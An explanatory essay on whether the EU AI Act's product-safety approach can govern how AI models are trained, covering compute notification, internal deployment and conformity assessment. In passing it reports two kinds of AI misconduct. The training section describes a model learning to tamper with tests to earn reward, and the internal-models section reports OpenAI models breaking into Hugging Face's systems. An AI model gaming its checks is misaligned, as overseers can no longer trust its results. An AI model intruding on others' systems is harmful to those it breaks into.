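# Can product safety regulation reach how AI models are trained?

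## What does product safety law regulate, and which parts of making a model are in question?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, "the Act") is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Its core follows the pattern of product safety law, which controls whether companies may sell products such as lifts, toys and medical devices in the EU. But much of what makes an advanced AI model safe or dangerous is determined before the model goes on sale, while the developer is choosing data, training the model and testing it. Most of the leading developers do that work in the United States and China. How far product safety law can govern this earlier work depends on how the law operates and how developers make models.

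### From essential requirements to recall

Most EU product laws share a common scheme, the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains it in a manual called the Blue Guide. The manual is not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, according to ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022). The Blue Guide deals mainly with goods such as machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys and drones.

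Lawmakers first set essential requirements, which state in general terms what a product must achieve, for instance that it must not endanger its users. Private European standards organisations then work out the technical detail. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal), its product is legally presumed to comply. Before selling the product, the manufacturer needs a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the requirements. As Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), the manufacturer often carries out this check itself, but for some products a notified body does it, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product, which may now circulate throughout the EU. After that, national market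 surveillance authorities monitor it. They can demand documents and order the company to correct the product, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from buyers.

Product safety law applies when a product is placed on the market, as the EU's newest toy law shows. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace a 2009 directive on 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025). Under Article 5 of the regulation, a company may place a toy on the market only if it meets the essential safety requirements. Placing on the market means, roughly, making a product available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The requirements apply wherever the toy was made, according to the Council of the EU's *Toy safety* page. A manufacturer may still exhibit a toy that breaks the safety rules at a trade fair, provided that a visible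 sign states that the toy does not comply and will not be sold until it does.

The law also covers how a toy is made. When a manufacturer places a toy on the market, it must ensure that it designed and made the toy in line with the safety requirements. It must analyse chemical, mechanical, electrical and other hazards beforehand and keep the technical file for ten years. Traces of a prohibited chemical are acceptable only if good manufacturing practice cannot avoid them and the toy is safe. A notified body that has certified a toy must review the certificate if the manufacturer changes the raw materials or the manufacturing process. But these rules apply to manufacturing only if the toy is offered in the EU. A company that makes a dangerous toy and never offers it there breaks none of them, however carelessly it made the toy.

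This arrangement makes sense for toys, because a toy can hurt a child only once a child has it. Whether it suits AI depends on whether a model can cause harm before it reaches any customer.

### Four stages of making a model

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and increasingly take actions on a computer. Developers use different methods and keep many details secret, but making a model falls into four broad stages.

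The developer first collects data such as web pages, books, code and licensed archives, and sometimes users' conversations and the output of earlier models. Staff remove duplicates and unwanted material, then decide how much of each kind of data to keep. These choices influence what the model will know, including how much it will know about making weapons or breaking into computers.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict text. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the first part of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then computes a loss, in the usual form

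L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that really came next. The loss is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, safety or helpfulness. A pre-trained model continues a text in whatever way its data make likely.

Behaviour-shaping training turns that predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring method gives each one a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. At this stage the developer also decides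 which requests the model should refuse and how it should behave when working alone. A poorly chosen reward can do damage. For example, a model rewarded only for code that passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

The last stage is internal testing, in which employees and invited outsiders measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers also test unfinished versions, and change the data or the reward when they dislike the results. Testing can itself be risky, because some tests give the model tools and let it act.

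Three parts of this process are candidates for regulation: the training data, the training objective, and the developer's internal tests. The objective is whatever training rewards or optimises, both in pre-training and in the later shaping of behaviour. For the tests, the questions are whether the developer must run them, when, and what must follow from a bad result. A toy law has rough counterparts for the data (the raw materials) and the tests (the safety assessment). It has none for the objective, because toys aren't trained and this branch of law has no concept of a manufacturing step that gives a product its dispositions.

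### One Act, two regimes

The Act treats AI in two different ways. The original part covers high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment. An AI component that keeps a toy's battery from overheating could qualify. A system is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its intended use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning the person or company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

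This part is almost entirely product law. The essential requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and conformity assessment, CE marking and market surveillance follow as they do for toys. It also assumes that every product has a purpose. Kaminski and Selbst write that the Act's drafters pictured AI that one actor develops and another uses for a particular purpose, and that this purpose determines how strictly the Act regulates the system. A large language model does not fit that picture, because the same model can draft a letter, write software and rank job applicants.

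The misfit arose because the Commission drafted the Act in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Concern about such systems then grew quickly, and according to Kaminski and Selbst, lawmakers inserted new provisions instead of rewriting the bill. These provisions, Chapter V of the Act, govern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Every provider of such a model has duties on documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source models, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Heavier duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). About 20 models had exceeded that threshold by May 2025,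 according to Epoch AI figures cited by Kaminski and Selbst. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion.

Chapter V of the EU AI Act uses the terms of product law but omits its central requirement, the conformity assessment, so no notified body examines a general-purpose model before it goes on the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules in place of national authorities. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require changes. Providers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. On paper, these rules are looser than those for high-risk systems, though providers of models with systemic risk must still evaluate and test them. One advantage for regulating training is that the duties fall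 on the company that trained the model.

The high-risk rules often do not apply to the company that trained the model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a provider builds an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement) on another company's model, the agent and the model are regulated separately. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a large American model. The firm must meet the high-risk requirements for the agent, while the American developer owes only the Chapter V duties for the model. The firm therefore faces the conformity assessment, even though it may never have seen the training data or chosen the reward.

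Legal scholars have also criticised the product framing on another ground. Petit and Almada, in *The EU AI Act* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Kaminski and Selbst note one such difference. Product law tolerates some harm and relies on recalls to limit it, while the question in EU rights law is normally whether somebody has violated a right at all. This criticism is mainly about weak protection for individuals, and it would apply even if the Act controlled training perfectly. Still, the Act's role in protecting rights helps explain why it regulates data so closely. Providers of high-risk systems must look for and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and such biases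 often come from the data.

### When the rules apply

The two regimes also start to apply on different dates. The original Article 113, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but had Chapter V apply a year earlier, except for the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change that part but postponed the high-risk rules.

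| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

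Lawmakers attributed the delay to practical problems, as both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. They also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope, so the essential requirements for AI in machines will come through machinery law. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

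As of December 2026, no provider yet has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment. The duties for general-purpose models have applied for sixteen months, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for four. Any effect of the Act's product requirements on training can still be judged only from the text of the law and how companies are preparing.

### Disclosure, process and result

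A law can "cover" training in very different senses. Kaminski and Selbst sort the high-risk requirements into those that are substantive, those that mainly produce documents, and those that mix procedure with substance. A similar division gives three degrees to which a law can reach training.

A duty to disclose is the weakest kind of duty. It requires the provider to record or reveal facts about how it trained the model, but leaves every choice about training to the provider. For example, a provider could meet the requirement for a public summary of training content without changing its training data, though it might choose different data if it knows that others will read the summary.

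A duty to follow a process requires the provider to take certain steps, such as assessing risks or running tests. For instance, developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them. The law can require this work without dictating what the developer trains the model to do.

A duty to achieve a result in training reaches furthest, because it requires the data, the objective or the trained model to have a particular property. The clearest example in the Act is Article 10, which requires training data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". A provider whose data fall short has to change the data. The wording still leaves wide room for argument, and much depends on how the technical standards define the requirement.

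The boundaries are not always clear. Providers must reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level, which involves both a process and a result. Many duties also require a result in the finished system without specifying how the provider must achieve it. For example, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which a provider might achieve through better training or through checks added afterwards. Such a duty reaches training only where there is no other workable way to comply.

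In its 2026 amendments, the European Union added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on providers marketing AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, suggest data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and usage restrictions, among others, as possible safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to comply by adding filters, without changing how it trains the model. But a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot count on users to keep the filters on, so the same rule may in practice regulate its training.

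## Does the law apply before a model is put on the market?

A duty about training can bind a developer only if the Act applies during training or later extends to what the developer did then. Under the Act's scope rules, nearly everything depends on a product reaching the EU market. But the European Commission treats some duties for the largest models as starting with pre-training, and one duty can arise even earlier. It is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses but never releases.

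### What brings a system or model into scope

Article 2(1) sets out who the Act applies to. Point (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, or that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the AI system's output in the EU.

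Placing a system or model on the market means making it available "on the Union market" for the first time (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free (Article 3(10)). Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)). Article 2(1) uses this last term only for systems, not models.

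| Event | AI system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the EU market, Article 2(1)(a) | Covered | Covered |
| Putting into service in the EU, including for own use, Article 2(1)(a) | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Use by a deployer in the EU, Article 2(1)(b) | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Use in the EU of output from a system run elsewhere, Article 2(1)(c) | Covered | Not mentioned |

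The law has three exclusions for research. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model that its provider "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider markets it or puts it into service. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the 2026 amendments kept research exclusions in the scope chapter.

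Under Recital 25, the Act should not apply to product-oriented research before the resulting system is placed on the market or put into service, but an AI system used to conduct research generally stays within the Act. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models apply once the provider places the model on the market. Under the same recital, a model also counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and then places that system on the market or puts it into service.

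### A lifecycle that begins with pre-training

Parts of the Act concern development directly, even though Article 2(8) alone would seem to exempt development before release. Such development normally includes pre-training, behaviour-shaping training and internal tests. Recital 1, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), lists development alongside marketing among the things the Act regulates. A general-purpose model's technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks that may stem from a model's development.

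The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers keep altering their models, for instance by merging the parameters of several versions, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks continuously throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Smaller experimental runs, such as those a developer might use to compare mixtures of data, can come before the lifecycle starts.

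Article 2(8) and the guidelines are compatible if marketing a model triggers duties that also cover how it was developed. A company that never markets its model would then have no duties under Chapter V, while one that does would be responsible for its conduct since pre-training began. Recital 25 supports this reading, because the exclusion for product-oriented research does not affect the duty to comply when a system reaches the market "as a result of such research and development activity".

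The transitional rules also suggest that the Act can cover training done before release. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this to the model's entire lifecycle. It does not require these providers to retrain the model or make it unlearn material where they cannot redo past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. There would be little need for this exception if training before release were permanently outside the Act.

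This reading works well for documentation, since a developer that kept records can write up the training process shortly before release. It works less well for continuous risk assessment, which can't be done after the fact. A developer that intends to sell in the EU must therefore act during training as if the duties already applied. One that decides to enter the EU only after training may already have missed some of them, and the guidelines do not specify what should happen then. If a developer skips every check, finds that its model is dangerous and scraps it, there is no marketed model for the duties to apply to.

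A narrower reading is also defensible. Article 2(8) excludes "any" development activity before marketing from the Act, while the lifecycle language the Commission relies on is in Recitals 114 and 115. Recitals can help interpret an article but cannot override it. On this reading, a provider must have a proper risk assessment and complete documentation by the day of release, including for risks that arose in development, but does not breach the Act if this work is unfinished during training. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

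### Why a developer may have to notify before training

The notification duty in Article 52(1) is harder to confine to the period after release, because it can arise before the relevant condition is met. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting a condition that creates the presumption of high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will meet one. In practice, the condition is usually the compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

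For some large language models, the European Commission accepts this approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

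C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The run would pass the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through. A provider may also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they are used, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of which is achieved), the same run would use about 9,400 chips for 90 days and pass the threshold after 25 days.

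But the company would know the outcome long before day 25, because a run that uses thousands of chips has to be planned in advance (Recital 112). Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the company finished its estimate on 1 March and planned to begin training on 1 April, the notice would be due by 15 March. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, since a longer run or later fine-tuning could take the total over the threshold.

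The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 is included. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models. They may also leave out the compute that trained a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. A company could therefore distil a capable model from a much larger one and remain under the threshold, although the Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk.

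A provider has to include little in the notice itself. It gives a compute estimate to two significant figures, which may be off by 30%, and explains the method. A provider that disputes the systemic-risk classification has to reveal more. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises it to describe its data curation and training techniques too. The regulator could therefore learn about a model's training before the model exists. Still, this is only disclosure, and a provider can notify without changing the planned training run.

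Under the guidelines, a provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model meets either condition for that class. In the example, the presumption would take effect on day 25 of training, well before any release. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, under which the duties for models apply once a provider has placed them on the market. The Commission implicitly answers this by looking at the developer's intentions. In August 2025 it expected notifications from companies that were training, or planning to train, systemic-risk models "with a view to" placing them on the market. A company with no plans for the EU market would apparently not have to notify the Commission, however large its training run.

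### Pistillo's four routes for internal models

Companies can make heavy use of a model before releasing it, or without ever selling it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is most concerned about companies using their best models to build even more capable ones. The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models, including one reserved for internal research, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Writing about that incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are outside the law's scope.

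Pistillo finds four ways in which internal deployment might fall under the Act. One is that it might count as "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal from external users. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available. A developer that gave staff in its Paris office access to an unreleased system could therefore be putting it into service.

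Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market, which depends on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company might "market" a model by giving it to its own employees in the EU. Pistillo acknowledges that this strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between marketing a system and putting it into service.

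The law may also apply when a company's staff use an AI system that it hasn't put on the market. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, whatever the use. If an American company's engineers in an EU office use a coding agent that the company built and hasn't released, the company may be a deployer located in the EU, wherever it developed the agent.

The last route is Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use a system's output. Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which could include research results. The law could therefore apply to an American developer that runs an AI research system entirely in the United States and sends its findings to colleagues in the EU, who use them.

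Three of the four arguments, even if they succeed, would bring only AI systems into scope. Bringing an internal coding or research agent into scope would impose few duties, because its use is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses and so it is not normally high-risk. The duties that matter most here, on evaluating models and reducing systemic risk, are in Chapter V and apply to general-purpose models.

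Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as marketed if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers who want a model to do useful work internally usually connect it to tools, code and computers, and the result is an AI system. The European Commission's AI Act service desk similarly says that agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems because they usually have some form of interface. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

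### When is AI research "scientific"?

A developer might argue that Article 2(6) exempts its internal model as a research tool, but Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the developer must have both built and deployed the model for scientific research alone. A general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy or reviews contracts would not qualify.

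The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To find the boundary, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which has a similar division. Under REACH, scientific research covers experimentation and analysis under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research covers work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, including trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. REACH exempts scientific research from some of its obligations and restrictions.

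Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, called "model organisms", would probably count as scientific, as would small models trained for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. Work on using chips better, or on a training method that fixes weaknesses in current products, would count as product-oriented.

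The comparison with REACH has limits, several of which Pistillo raises. A tonne is easy to measure, while AI research has no agreed equivalent. Some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The EU's data protection law takes the opposite approach to a project's purpose, since its recitals interpret scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine when a general discovery about learning can become part of the next commercial model. REACH shows that EU law can separate the two kinds of research, but not that the Act's drafters intended the same distinction.

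Pistillo reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, so it would end once employees start using the system for its intended purpose. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers all of the work before then or only some of it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, states that pre-training and post-training do not in themselves trigger the Act. So even on this broad reading, deployment triggers the Act, and a model still in training with no deployment planned would remain outside it.

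### The case against covering internal use

The contrary reading relies on the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which uses "placing on the market or putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for models, in the same sentence. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate, and it would mean very little if every internal use of a model inside a system counted as marketing. When Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption based on Recital 109, he cites EU case law against letting a recital depart from an article. A developer could cite the same case law against his use of Recital 97.

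Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the next sentence says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the internal-use exemption is unavailable for such models, or only that they get no special relief once they are on the market.

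The European Commission's guidelines go further than the developers' reading but do not cover every internal use. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a product or service the company supplies to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not specify whether building the next model is "essential" to selling it. The argument that it is gets stronger as AI does more of the work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive has reported that AI generated about 90% of the company's code.

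Developers could also argue from Article 2(8), which excludes development activity on a model before its release from the Act. When a company uses one model to build another, that use is arguably development activity on the new model. Pistillo would answer that the exclusion covers work on a system before its own deployment, not what the system does once in use. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps most AI systems used for research within the Act.

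Pistillo's position looks fairly strong for a systemic-risk model that employees use inside the EU, because the definition of putting into service, the integration rule and the word "always" all support it. It is much weaker when all the use is outside the EU. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines as it gains experience, and it is following the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research, among other developments.

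### What regulators would still miss

Kwon and Casper compare the EU rules with two American state laws and a federal bill, and argue that clearer scope rules would not be enough. They find that the scope of the laws is often ambiguous, that compliance checks suit products that change in distinct versions, and that regulators know too little about what companies run internally. They largely follow Pistillo's reasoning on the scope of the EU Act, so their agreement adds little independent support. California's law, by comparison, expressly mentions internal use but does not define "extensive" use.

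Frequent changes make regulation harder even when a model is clearly in scope. A company can fine-tune an internal model every week, give it new tools and connect it to other models without issuing a new version. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers must reassess a systemic-risk model when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their earlier safety case. This rule suits gradual change better than an annual review would, but the provider decides what is material. Many small changes could add up to a large gain in capability without any one of them prompting a reassessment.

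The information gap may be the hardest to close. Customers, researchers and journalists notice problems in released models, but outsiders can observe little about an internal one. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a detailed report on a model when the provider places it on the market. For a model used only internally, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. It can request more information, but it has to know what to request. The compute notification partly helps because it makes developers identify large models themselves, but it applies only if they intend to enter the EU market.

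### Three invented models

Suppose a Californian company trains three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each with the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations of the earlier example. The company plans from the outset to sell access to Alder in the EU. It counts as a provider even though it is based outside the EU, and it must appoint a representative there before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of completing its compute estimate, so the notice may be due before training starts. Under the Commission's reading, the company must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the time pre-training begins. On the narrower reading, that work need only be in place by release.

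The company offers Birch only in the United States and does not intend to market it in the EU, so it owes no notice or risk assessment under the Act. But if an American software firm builds Birch into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission considers Birch to be on the EU market too, with the company as its provider. The company can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the software firm becomes the provider and owes duties about a training run it never controlled. If the company itself later released Birch in the EU, it could no longer make the risk assessments that it should have made during training.

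Cedar is used only inside the company, where staff in California use it to write training code, generate data and run experiments for a successor. The scientific research exemption is unlikely to apply, since this is product development, but the company may not need it. Putting a system into service requires use in the EU, and Cedar is not used there. This also weakens the argument that the law covers Cedar because it is integrated into a system, since that system has been neither marketed nor put into service in the EU. The company has no EU staff whose use of Cedar would make it a deployer there. Applying the law because Cedar's output is used in the EU would require treating the successor, or the code and data behind it, as that output. Even then, the law would impose few duties on the system it covered.

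The best argument that the law covers Cedar relies on the Commission's example of internal processes essential to a product. If the company sells the successor in the EU and could not have built it without Cedar, the Commission might say that Cedar is on the market too. That would be a very broad reading of "on the Union market", and a court might well reject it.

If the successor goes on sale in the EU, the Act indirectly covers some of Cedar's work. The company must document how it trained the successor, and the compute used to generate private training data with Cedar counts towards the successor's total. The compute used to train Cedar does not count if the successor is distilled from Cedar. If the company keeps the successor in California too, none of these duties clearly applies to either model.

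## Can a conformity assessment examine how a system was trained?

Some of the Act's essential requirements for high-risk AI systems concern training, so the conformity assessment has to cover it. For most uses on the Act's list, the company selling the system carries out this assessment itself. For some other systems, a notified body carries it out and can inspect the training data. If the data are inadequate, the notified body must refuse a certificate, and the company must retrain the system before applying again. Assessment by a notified body is the clearest case of product safety law reaching training, but it applies to only some high-risk systems.

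### Data, procedures and records

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems whose development involves training a model on data. It covers training data, which set the model's parameters; validation data, which developers use to tune the training process; and testing data, which they keep for an independent check at the end. All three must meet the criteria quoted earlier (relevance, representativeness and freedom from errors), be as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose, and suit the people and settings the system is meant for. Recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the same criteria to labels, the "right answers" attached to training examples.

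Under Article 10(2), which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, the provider's data management must also cover design choices, how it collected the data and where the data came from. The provider must look for gaps in the data, and find and correct biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination.

The 2026 amendments left these duties almost unchanged. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves one paragraph of Article 10 into a new Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

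Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures. The system must cover design, quality control and every operation on data before release, including acquisition, labelling and filtering. It must also set out which tests the company runs before, during and after development, and how often. The company could not honestly write these procedures after training, so the article affects how it works during training. But the company largely decides what the procedures contain, and the amended article scales them to the company's size.

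The provider must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must cover, including the training methods, the origin and selection of the data, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and signed and dated test reports. It must also cover the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is "designed to optimise for". That last item is the training objective, but the annex only requires the provider to describe it. The documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, not to the public.

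### Why most providers assess themselves

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own AI system, and no outsider has to see the training data before the system goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. It also checks that the actual design and development process, and its plans for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and affixes the CE marking. It must usually also register the system in an EU database, but the entry needs only a "basic and concise" description of the information the system uses and how it operates.

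Article 43 determines which procedure applies. The table below refers to common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
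| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| The same biometric uses, where standards are missing, restricted or not fully applied | Annex VII | Yes |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The product's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Depends on the product law |

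According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that goes through Annex VII.

The lawmakers explained in Recital 125 why they preferred self-assessment. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks of other AI systems, so the Act limits their role "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

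Self-assessment is a reasonable answer to a shortage of qualified assessors, but it leaves outside checks weakest where biased data may matter most. A company selling a credit-scoring system chooses the data and then judges whether they are representative. Under Article 74, national authorities can demand full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, including self-assessed ones. But they must first decide to investigate, and by then the system will usually be in use.

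### What a notified body can examine

The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* combines an audit of the provider's quality management with an examination of the particular system. For the audit, the provider submits its procedures and a list of the AI systems they cover. The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17. Once it has approved them, the provider must keep following them and report any planned changes.

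For the system itself, the provider submits the technical documentation to a notified body of its choice. Where relevant, the notified body must have "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as its work requires, and it may access the data remotely. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself.

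Access to the model is harder to get. The notified body must need it to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must make a reasoned request. It may then examine "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. Leaving the model until last makes sense for a small classifier, where data and test results may answer most questions. It suits large language models less well, because an assessor may learn little by reading samples from trillions of tokens of training data.

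The provider must also let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. The annex does not limit this to premises in the EU. The notified body carries out periodic audits after certification, and the provider must tell it about changes that could affect compliance. Large changes may require a new assessment.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that the 2026 amendments applied more of Annex VII to AI in regulated products without changing the annex's wording. Its rules on data access, model access and retraining already covered these products, and the amended Article 43(3) adds the audit of quality management and the later surveillance. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer can still do this,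 but only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems.

### The retraining rule

Point 4.6 of Annex VII requires the notified body to refuse the certificate, with detailed reasons, if a system does not meet the essential requirements. If the failure concerns the data used to train the system, "re-training of the AI system will be needed" before the provider applies for a new assessment. In that case, the refusal must explain specifically what was wrong with the data.

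Suppose a company submits an emotion recognition system meant for people of all ages but trained almost entirely on the faces of young adults. Adding a filter that rejects uncertain results might help the system meet an accuracy requirement, but it would not fix a breach of Article 10, because the training data would still be unrepresentative. The company would have to obtain better data or narrow the intended purpose to young adults, and in either case retrain the system before reapplying.

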